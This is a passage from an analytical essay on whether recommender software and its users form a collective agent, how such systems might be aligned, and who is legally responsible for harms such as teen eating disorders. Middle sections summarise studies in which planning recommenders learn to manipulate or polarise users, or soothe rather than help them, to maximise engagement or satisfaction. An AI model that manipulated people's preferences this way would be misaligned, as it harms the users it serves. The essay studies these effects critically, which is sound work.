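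The concentration of attention depended heavily on the software, and the simulated users didn't restore it when the software stopped promoting popular posts. By Pettit's test, it was a side effect rather than a goal. Political separation arose even without engagement ranking, and removing the ranking changed it little. Those results are reasons not to blame real rankings for all of the separation, or treat it as a goal of the software and users together.

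The simulation's stronger link between partisanship and influence is harder to reconcile with the Twitter audit, where the chronological feed was the less partisan one. But the audit covered the tweets people saw at one moment, in a network that had formed with ranking in place, while the simulation tracked who gained followers as a network grew from nothing.

How much we can learn from the simulation depends on how closely language models behave like people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides some evidence that they behave similarly. In its simulation of 13,835 users, adding verified news to their feeds increased engagement with news, as in a comparable study of humans and by a similar amount per unit of added news. But that simulation lasted 20 steps and concerned a direct response to what users saw. A small error in how a model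 chooses whom to follow could grow over thousands of steps. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those models might share the same biases. They present their findings as a starting point for further research.

They also tried to reduce the separation between parties by showing users more posts from the other side. The separation barely changed, but only because each simulated user still preferred posts they agreed with and responded mainly to those.

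## What it would mean to align the collective

Even if the collective has no goals, its users may want it to behave differently. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes alignment as trying to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, although nobody can specify the right action for every case. On a platform, this effort could have any of three targets.

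Engineers could try to align the software with the interests of each user. *The Principal–Agent Problem in User–Algorithm Interactions* models the user as someone who delegates a task to a representative, as a client does to a broker. Governments or the company's own staff could instead try to align the company with the interests of the public, including people who never open the app but live with the result of an election or an outbreak of measles. A third target is the behaviour of the collective as a whole, which would be aligned if it matched the arrangement the participants would choose together, rather than each choosing only their own feed.

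The public and the participants may want different things. Everyone on a local forum might endorse a feed full of rumours about people in the next town, even though those people would object if asked.

None of these targets requires the collective to be an agent. Traffic has no goals, but engineers can still try to make it flow in a way that drivers would endorse. If the collective were an agent, aligning it would be harder, because it might work against the changes.

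### Why serving each user may not serve them all

Suppose a platform has 100 users, and each enjoys reading attacks on political opponents. A feed full of attacks benefits its reader by 1 unit, but it also makes public debate a little nastier, which harms every user by 0.02 units. Software that serves one user's interests will fill that user's feed with attacks, for a net gain of 0.98. If it does the same for everyone, each user gains 1 and loses 100 × 0.02 = 2. All of them are worse off than if nobody's feed contained attacks, even though each feed was the best choice for its user given what the others were reading.

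The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok are in a similar position. A better recommender would make the app more rewarding for each student whose friends use it, but it would not help the students leave together.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides some support for this concern. In a controlled experiment, rankings that were both personalised and based on engagement made audiences more polarised and led people to consume more ideologically extreme material. But engagement is a poor measure of people's interests, so the experiment doesn't show that software serving their real interests would have the same effect.

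### From individual rules to group outcomes

Even if the participants agreed on an outcome, someone would still have to find rules that produce it. Cristianini and colleagues give the example of social network executives who want to prevent outrageous content. Sociologists call the general difficulty of finding such rules the micro–macro problem. The main cases where it can be solved come from mechanism design, the part of game theory concerned with designing rules for selfish players.

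The best-known exception is the auction. Suppose a seller wants a bicycle to go to whoever values it most, but doesn't know who that is. Three bidders privately value it at $100, $80 and $50. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder gets the bicycle for $80. Bidding $90 would not have lowered that price, and bidding $70 would have lost the bicycle. The second bidder could win by bidding $110, but would then pay $100 for something worth $80 to them. Nobody gains by lying, so selfish bidders produce the result the seller wanted.

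In an auction, the seller can state the intended result exactly, and bidders can only name a price. On a platform, people disagree about what a good feed would be, and they can respond to a new rule by writing something its designers didn't anticipate. Their clicks are also a less reliable guide to what they want than an honest bid.

A campaign with the stated aim of reducing late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms increased it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the campaign, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the recommendation scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had been shown one. The researchers followed 200,000 people, half of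 them from that tenth. It increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the software had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos and had therefore rarely shown them any. The reminders produced new data about these people, and the software then recommended more celebrity entertainment. Use didn't fall and then recover, so the campaign fails the test for a goal that requires evidence of corrective action. The software's ordinary learning is enough to explain the result, without supposing that the system resisted restraint. The platform had added a persuasive video to a feed that was still built to hold attention. Penalizing late-night viewing in the ranking objective might have worked better.

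### When the system changes the people who judge it

An auction takes the bidders' preferences as given, but a recommender system can change what people want, and they will then judge the system by their new preferences.

Suppose a system shows a user one item now and one later, and earns a point for each click. Item X has a 0.5 chance of a click each time. Item Y has a 0.4 chance now, but seeing it makes the user like it more, so its chance later is 0.8. A system that looks only one step ahead picks X, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A system that plans two steps ahead compares 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected points with 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and picks Y.

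Whether the planner has served the user better depends on which preferences count. Suppose someone who has acquired the taste for Y would click on X with probability only 0.3.

| Preferences used as the standard | X both times | Y both times |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original preferences | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| The user's preferences at each moment | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
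| The user's preferences after the change | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

Many people would side with the later preferences if Y is jazz but with the original ones if Y is a conspiracy theory, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

### Why one-step systems are not a safe choice

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, that companies can't easily avoid the problem by using systems that look only one step ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing users' interests or driving away the users who are hardest to predict. A one-step system would score better after such changes, but it doesn't learn to cause them, because its training never connects an earlier choice with a later success. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive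 to cause the changes "hidden".

Changing the training method can reveal the incentive. In one test, a system repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned it half a point more immediately but a whole point less in the next round. Systems with ordinary one-step training learned to defect, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained many such systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, even though each one's own training counted only immediate reward.

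In a simulated news service, this kind of training produced more accurate predictions of users' clicks, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each system to a different set of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A company could unintentionally reveal the same incentive. If it tries several rankings for a month and keeps the one that brings the most people back, it selects for long-term effects on users, even if each ranking optimizes only one step ahead.

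### Models of manipulation and its limits

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied an algorithm that plans ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance of clicking on the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more loyal to their own, as some studies of social media suggest.

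The algorithm learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked.

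A cruder strategy, which recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then kept to the most successful source, earned about as many clicks. The algorithm therefore polarised the simulated users for little benefit, and it did so each time the researchers retrained it. But the researchers had built the effect of opposing articles into the simulation, so the result shows that an algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect but doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people.

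Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make a planning system less manipulative. They used three standards to judge the items that simulated users chose: the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough substitute for life without a recommender. The researchers then trained another planner to do well by all three standards.

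| System | Value by preferences at the time | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planner trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner got the most engagement (first column) by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The planner trained on all three standards got 30% less engagement than the ordinary planner, but only 8% less than the one-step system. A company already using an ordinary planner might not accept a 30% loss. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

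Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide which preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight answers and finds problems with all of them. Serving people's original preferences can hold them to views they would have outgrown. Serving their preferences at each moment rewards a system for making them easier to please, and serving their final preferences leaves it even freer to do so. Looking only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation but can encourage clickbait, because the system doesn't account for the trust it later loses.

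A more cautious answer among the eight allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. If showing X counts as doing nothing, this rule forbids showing Y, even when Y is jazz, because the user's original preferences favour X. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

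*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. Someone has to choose the baseline, and the right choice may depend on a person's culture and stage of life. A limit for each person also does little to protect a group. Moving every voter one percentage point towards the same party might stay within everyone's limit and still decide an election.

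Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions, they are better off with a policy that adapts to the drift than with a fixed one, even though they consume less content.

In all these models, the software or its training process changes users by manipulating them. The danger would be the same even if the collective were not an agent.

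### Ranking by what people say they want

A company can ask a sample of users which posts they want to see, train a model to predict the answers for everyone else, and rank posts by those predictions instead of predicted clicks. It can also let users choose what their feeds prioritize. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to assess posts, so that users can reorder their feeds by any of 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness. Threads already lets users say in ordinary language what they want to see.

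In the audit of Twitter, a feed based on what people said they wanted was less angry, but it contained about as many attacks on the other side. The 100 users in the example above could likewise sincerely say they want to read attacks, so a ranking based on their answers would leave them just as badly off.

It might help if a survey instead asked users what they wanted everybody's feed to contain. All 100 would then do best to answer that it should contain no attacks, which is the outcome they would jointly endorse. Real users would disagree, however, and Stray and colleagues list how to define values and settle such trade-offs as open problems in the field.

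The timing of a survey matters too. People who answer after a year of using a feed may approve of it partly because it has changed them. If the company relies on their older answers instead, it may keep recommending things they no longer like.

Ranking by stated preferences gives the software better information about what individuals want. It works equally well whether or not the software and its users form a group agent, so the company can use it without settling that question.

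### Ranking that rewards approval across divided groups

Bridging rankings promote posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose a platform has two political groups of equal size. Post P appeals to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and post Q appeals to 45% of each. Ranking by average approval puts P first, by 50% to 45%. If the software instead multiplies the two groups' approval rates, P scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and Q scores 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20, so Q comes first.

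A ranking in which a post needs support from two groups is closer to joint endorsement than one that serves each user separately. But somebody has to decide which groups count, and a minority that belongs to neither may have no influence. Both groups may also approve of something false.

*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment that compared several ranking algorithms. A bridging algorithm increased consensus between liberals and conservatives in some cases. An "intelligence" algorithm made participants' factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did. A platform that wants both agreement and accuracy may therefore have to combine methods.

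### Field experiments with redesigned rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative rankings on a much larger scale, including some that a panel of experts had selected through a competition. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from Facebook, Reddit and X and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election.

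The project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that the alternative rankings lowered a measure of polarisation that the researchers had chosen in advance. If that holds for other platforms, companies have less reason to fear that a less divisive feed will drive away their audience. But the researchers changed only what people saw on desktop computers, and many people mostly use these platforms on their phones.

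Another field experiment used Bluesky, a social network whose open design let researchers control the ranking without the company's help. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the researchers' "diversified extremity" algorithm gave people a more accurate idea of their community's norms without making the platform less enjoyable. This matters for joint endorsement because people who overestimate how much others approve of outrage may go along with a feed that most of them dislike.

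Bridging and the other redesigned rankings do not depend on the collective being an agent. But if it were an agent that sought quarrels, the benefits of these rankings should fade as authors and readers found new ways to start quarrels. The experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X could not test this because it changed only the participants' feeds.

### Recommenders that work for the user

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* that today's recommender systems rely on surveillance, concentrate power and weaken users' control over what they see. They propose having language models choose content on users' behalf instead, which could match people with what they want while respecting their privacy and autonomy.

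In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) considers assistants that run on the user's side and act only for the user. Such an assistant can compare several platforms and has more information about its user than any one of them does. Sun expects such assistants to suit shopping better than entertainment. A person can delegate buying a laptop, where only the result matters, but not enjoying a video. An assistant could still filter a feed or schedule what its user watches.

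The assistant may misunderstand what its user wants. Sun gives the example of someone who asks for a reliable laptop for work and gets the cheapest one with decent reviews, although they also cared about its weight. Sellers might also write product descriptions to fool assistants, much as authors write posts to suit a ranking.

Working for the user doesn't remove the incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. If its training rewards her later satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, leaving her satisfied but eating badly.

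Loyal assistants would not solve the problem of the 100 users either, since each would still have a reason to choose attacks for its own user. They could solve it only by agreeing on a common policy.

This remedy doesn't depend on the collective being an agent, but it would affect whether the collective is one. A shared ranking objective is one of the few things that unify a platform, so if every user had a separate recommender with its own objective, there would be less reason to regard the users and their software as one agent.

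### Coordinated action by users

Users can also change the feed by acting together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people who used platforms with recommender systems and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Some campaigns ask supporters to boost creators whose work they believe the software suppresses.

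Such a campaign can work because recommender systems predict what one person will like from the behaviour of others. If only a few readers like an unusual kind of book, the software may treat their taste as noise and recommend bestsellers to them. Fans of bestsellers can help by engaging with the unusual books until the pattern is strong enough for the software to learn. If they do this too much, the software will classify them as fans of those books, and their own recommendations will get worse. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right amount of this engagement improves some people's recommendations without making anyone else's worse.

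They tested the idea with records from Goodreads, a website where readers list and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then simulated a campaign by 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. Each of these readers added one of ten niche books to their shelf, as well as older books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved considerably, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a mainstream audience, though, and people could use the same technique to promote spam or propaganda.

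The company may also benefit from a campaign against its platform's algorithm. Fedorova and colleagues point out that such a campaign increases engagement, and so can raise the company's advertising revenue.

People who join a campaign to boost a book have to do a little more of something, whereas the 100 users would have to give up reading attacks. Each user would be better off quietly breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so they would need a way to enforce it, such as asking the company to change the ranking for everyone.

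Coordinated action doesn't require the software and users to form an agent already, but it could create a different group agent. The members of a campaign know what they are contributing to, and they may have organisers who choose the books and can defend their choice. If the campaign lasts and has a regular procedure for settling disagreements, it will have a much better claim to be a group agent than the platform's users and software together.

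## Who can be held accountable

The organisers of a campaign can be held accountable for what its members do together, but when nobody planned a harm, it is harder to find someone to hold accountable. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl watches a few videos about dieting, her feed fills with them, and within months she is seriously ill with an eating disorder. Many people contributed by making the videos, watching them, writing the ranking code or approving its objective, and most of them have never heard of her.

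### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harmful act for which the available people seem to deserve less blame than the act calls for. List adopts a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, according to which a gap arises when three things are true:

- A "merely minimal agent" performs the act. It is able to act, but we don't hold it responsible for what it does.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for the act.
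- An ordinary person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

A dog that bites a child can meet this definition, so some gaps are more worrying than others.

The usual example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and sank, killing almost two hundred people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no warning light to show they were open. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster. English law at the time could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its mind was guilty, and prosecutors could not prove that anyone was. List would close this gap in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible, for example by fining it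 or restricting its permission to operate.

By Himmelreich's definition, the collective of software and users can leave a responsibility gap only if it is at least a minimal agent. Even if it isn't one, the girl's illness differs from hurricane damage. List points out that natural disasters don't normally result from anyone's intentional actions, whereas corporate harms do. The company operating the platform acted when it chose the ranking objective, and the software may itself be a minimal agent. So there could be a gap even if the collective isn't an agent, depending on how much responsibility the company and the people around it bear.

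### Conditions and roles

List gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The entity must be a moral agent, able to judge what is right or wrong and to act on that judgement. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to assess its choices. And it must control which option it takes.

In List's view, when a company meets these conditions, its members share the blame for what it does only if they have played certain roles. A manager who knowingly and willingly carries out a decision has an enacting role, a director or owner who permits it has an authorising role, and a founder who set up the company's procedures has a designing role. The operators, owners and programmers of an AI system can play the same roles.

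The engineers who built the girl's feed played a designing role. They are moral agents, but what they know and control varies a lot. Someone who works on notifications may not know how diet videos spread. At Facebook, at least one employee suspected in advance that the new weights would favour controversial posts. An engineer who foresees a problem like this, reports it and is overruled has done much of what the role requires.

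Executives authorise the ranking objective and can order staff to change it, so they have more control than anyone else. They often know less than their staff about how the feed works, but List's condition requires only reasonable access to information. An executive whose company has studied the feed's effects on teenagers can't plead ignorance just because they didn't read the report.

The people who made the diet videos are responsible for what they published, and someone who urges teenagers to starve themselves bears heavy responsibility. But much of the harm may come from the sequence of videos, which no creator chose or could have seen. A recipe for a low-calorie lunch is harmless to most viewers, while two hundred such videos in a week could be dangerous for this viewer.

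Ordinary users contributed to the sequence because the software learned from their viewing what to recommend next. Few could have known that watching any particular video had this effect, and none could have prevented the result by watching something else. List's account treats such people as mere causal contributors. Users who deliberately promote harmful videos differ because they know what they are trying to do to other people's feeds.

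The girl is also a user, so if users are parts of the collective, she is part of the agent that harmed her. This is coherent, because a state can wrong its own citizens. But a wronged citizen can sue the state, which has officials who can apologise and a treasury that can pay.

The collective fails List's first condition because it isn't conversable. Its knowledge is also split between the software, which has a record of what the girl watched, and her parents, who know that she has stopped eating. The software gives the collective some control over what she sees, but the collective has no control over the ranking objective. It is at most a minimal agent.

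The company can meet all three conditions, so a gap is less likely than the number of contributors suggests. A gap is most likely when the company could not have foreseen the harm. This may have been the case in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where a video platform's bedtime reminders increased late-night use when they were meant to reduce it. But such a gap closes once the company has measured the effect, because it could then foresee what the same reminders would do if it ran them again.

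### Mixed groups of people and software

Companies increasingly leave their decisions to software, which could make it harder to hold the companies responsible. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox considers groups that include both humans and AI agents. Like many philosophers, Storrs-Fox assumes that today's AI systems can't understand moral matters. A mixed group can still understand them through its human members, but it is culpable for an act only if it could apply that understanding to the act. According to Storrs-Fox, this requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

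Suppose an aircraft manufacturer replaces its safety inspectors with AI agents, and one of the agents passes a faulty door. The company's lawyers and accountants understand that it is wrong to endanger passengers. But if they have no part in inspections, their understanding can't affect whether the door passes, and the company may not be culpable for passing it.

Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which roles humans must fill. Clicking seems a poor candidate for such a role, even though clicks help produce the ranking and are made by people who understand right and wrong. A person who clicks on a diet video is deciding only what to watch, not whether a stranger should see it.

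Reporting a post comes closer, because the user is judging that something is wrong with it. But reports enter X's ranking formula only as a prediction of whether each viewer will report the post. A report can also reach a human moderator, who decides whether to remove the post. The user's judgement can then affect what other people see, but only if the company's staff consider it and act.

By the same argument, the company may not be culpable for each recommendation taken separately, because no employee decided to show the girl any of the videos. But employees chose the rule that produced all the recommendations, and they could have taken moral considerations into account when choosing it. A company that adopts a ranking rule it knows will harm some teenagers is culpable for doing so, even if no human looks at a single feed.

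Storrs-Fox also explains why one can't always blame the human members of a mixed group instead. A firm's left-handed employees are probably not a group agent, because they have no goals or actions apart from the firm's. They would not become one if AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs. The mixed group might then be the only group to hold responsible.

Little coordinates a platform's users apart from the platform itself. The company that operates it, however, has its own goals, budget and procedures, and would keep them for a short time even if every user left. We can therefore hold the company responsible as a group without treating the recommender system and its users as an agent.

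### Licences and liability

To prevent gaps in responsibility, List proposes that governments let a powerful organisation operate in a high-stakes setting only if its procedures make it fit to be held responsible. An autonomous AI system would need a licence on similar terms. Either the system would have to be fit to be held responsible, or its legal representatives would have to take full responsibility and have enough money or insurance to pay for any harm. List wants to stop companies from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

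Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes. List's examples include cars, medicine and weapons. A ranking rule that affects hundreds of millions of teenagers might qualify, even though the stakes of recommending one video are low.

List describes two ways to make an AI system behave morally. Engineers can program constraints into it or train it on examples of good decisions. A constraint could prevent a feed from showing anyone under 18 more than three diet videos a day. An inspector could check this easily, but the rule might also block videos that help people recover from eating disorders. A system trained on the decisions of experienced clinicians might distinguish these videos from harmful ones, though it would be harder to verify that it always did. List also mentions an "ethical black box", which would record a system's internal states, as a flight recorder does, so that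 investigators could reconstruct why it acted as it did.

For systems that can't be made into moral agents, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for harm even without being at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects both to strict liability and to requiring AI to be moral. It argues that the moral requirement is too demanding, because nobody may be able to build a system that meets it, and society would meanwhile lose the benefits of systems that don't. For example, a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors is worth having even if it can't reason about ethics, and regulators can test it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

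According to the reply, strict liability assigns too much responsibility. A gap arises because nobody is fully responsible, so it is unfair to make somebody pay as though they were. It is also doubtful, according to the reply, that anyone controls an adaptive medical tool the way a board controls a company. The tool may keep changing after the developer sells it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. The most plausible version of strict liability would hold companies responsible for what they produce, which requires no special rule for AI.

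These objections have less force for a platform. The software runs on the company's own computers, where staff can monitor it constantly and change it. X, for example, changed one of its recommender's weights four times in about four months. This control is much closer to a board's control of a company than to a manufacturer's control of a device in a distant hospital. It may still be unfair to hold the company accountable for harms it could not have discovered.

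The reply suggests no-fault insurance as a way to compensate patients without blaming anyone, but this may do little to prevent harm. Suppose a new kind of notification earns a company $10 million and does $15 million of harm to users, and nobody can prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company would lose $5 million by keeping the notifications, so it would drop them. If it and nine other companies contributed equally to an insurance fund, it would pay $1.5 million of the compensation and gain $8.5 million by keeping them, unless the insurer raised the company's premium to match the harm.

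### Blaming everyone, or only individuals

If people blame the software and its users together for the girl's illness, the company has a ready excuse. Its spokesperson can truthfully say that users made the videos and chose to watch them. Nobody can make the collective pay or apologise, since it has no money of its own and no way to speak. A fine would have to come from the company, which may as well be held responsible itself, or from the users, including the girl.

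Blaming only individuals has the opposite drawback, because it can leave no one fully culpable for a serious harm. Storrs-Fox gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which treated thousands of patients with blood products despite a known and significant risk of infection. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many of them had contributed little, worked under pressure or understood only part of the situation, so each might deserve only a small share of blame. Storrs-Fox argues that only the British state was fully culpable for the catastrophe.

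On a platform, blaming individuals would also leave the cause in place. If the company dismissed the engineer who chose a harmful weight, the next engineer would inherit the same targets. A reviewer of List's paper suggested barring people guilty of bad conduct from their profession. This might make staff more careful, but it would work better alongside penalties on the company than instead of them.

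Holding the company responsible avoids both problems and doesn't excuse anyone else. A creator who tells teenagers to starve themselves is just as much to blame when the company promotes the video.

Some harms may remain for which neither the company nor any individual is to blame. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, users separated by party even when the software stopped favouring popular posts. If real networks behave the same way, a company could do everything reasonable and its users could still be divided by party. List accepts that people can have a responsibility to prevent damage even when nobody is to blame for it, as governments do with floods. Similarly, a law could require a company to look for such harms and reduce them, even if nobody has proved that it did something wrong.

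### Whose expression is a recommendation?

In the United States, a company's liability for its feed depends partly on whether the recommendations are its own expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects a company's own speech from government interference. A company would therefore like its ranking to count as publishing other people's posts when somebody sues over a harm, and as its own speech when a state tries to regulate it.

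In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate and rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that only shows people what it predicts they will like.

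Eight weeks later, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and her mother said TikTok had recommended a video of it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims based on that recommendation. The court added that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

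Other courts have disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in Charleston in 2015 argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 barred her claims because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the appeals court in San Francisco refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. In its view, whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about how it works.

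The question the Supreme Court left open is the closest these cases come to giving users a part in the ranking. If a feed only reflected users' behaviour, one could argue that it did not express the company's views. But a ranking also depends on the weights the company chooses, as in the example of posts A and B.

Even then, the users would not become part of the speaker. Under Section 230, more than one party can be responsible for creating a piece of content, such as when a website helps to write an illegal advert. But the law treats them as separate contributors, and a court can hold one liable without the other.

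### Lawsuits over addictive design

Lawyers for young people have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts. In the first of these cases to reach a verdict in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June, the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal.

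This verdict shows how the law can avoid the result of the ferry case. The jury did not have to find a guilty engineer or executive first. Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, whatever its staff were thinking. A company can also be liable for being a substantial factor in a harm, even if other people contributed. A reviewer of List's paper noted that, because the standard of reasonable conduct is objective, the law might even apply it to the acts of an AI system that can't reason morally, and make the company that uses the system pay.

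The second Los Angeles case ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the last remaining defendant and settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

The largest case so far is the one American states brought against Meta. They accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Eight days into the trial, on 26 August 2026, the two sides announced a settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years, and the court entered it as a judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings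 the total to about $18 billion, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) notes. The settlement doesn't directly affect thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

The $17 billion payment is large for a consumer protection case but small relative to Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Spread evenly over ten years, the payment would cost Meta less than 1% of that revenue each year.

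The changes to the apps may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18, including a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift, and the option of a non-personalised feed. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies and can take concerns to the attorneys general, which should make it harder for Meta to claim it didn't know about a problem.

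Some of the terms concern how users affect one another. Meta may no longer show people under 18 how many likes or reactions a post has received, which weakens one of the rewards that teach people what to post. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A strict limit on one app is easier to accept when rival apps have it too, much as the students would give up TikTok only if others did. The states therefore considered users' influence on one another when they designed the remedy, but every obligation in it falls on Meta. They treated teenagers as people to protect and did not accuse them of taking part in the harm.

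### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on online service providers before anyone has proved a harm. All platforms that use recommender systems must explain those systems' main parameters in their terms of service. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include damage to public debate, elections and mental health. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

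The Commission has begun to apply these duties to feeds. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X to examine whether the company had properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems, including its move to a ranking based on Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. This finding doesn't decide the case, and TikTok can reply to it.

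The Act comes closer than American law to describing the loop between software and users. Providers must consider risks from both the design of their services and how people use them, including deliberate manipulation. If authors learn to provoke quarrels because the ranking rewards it, the provider must include this in its assessment. But the Act treats users as a source of risk and as people with rights, and requires only the provider to assess the risks and make changes.

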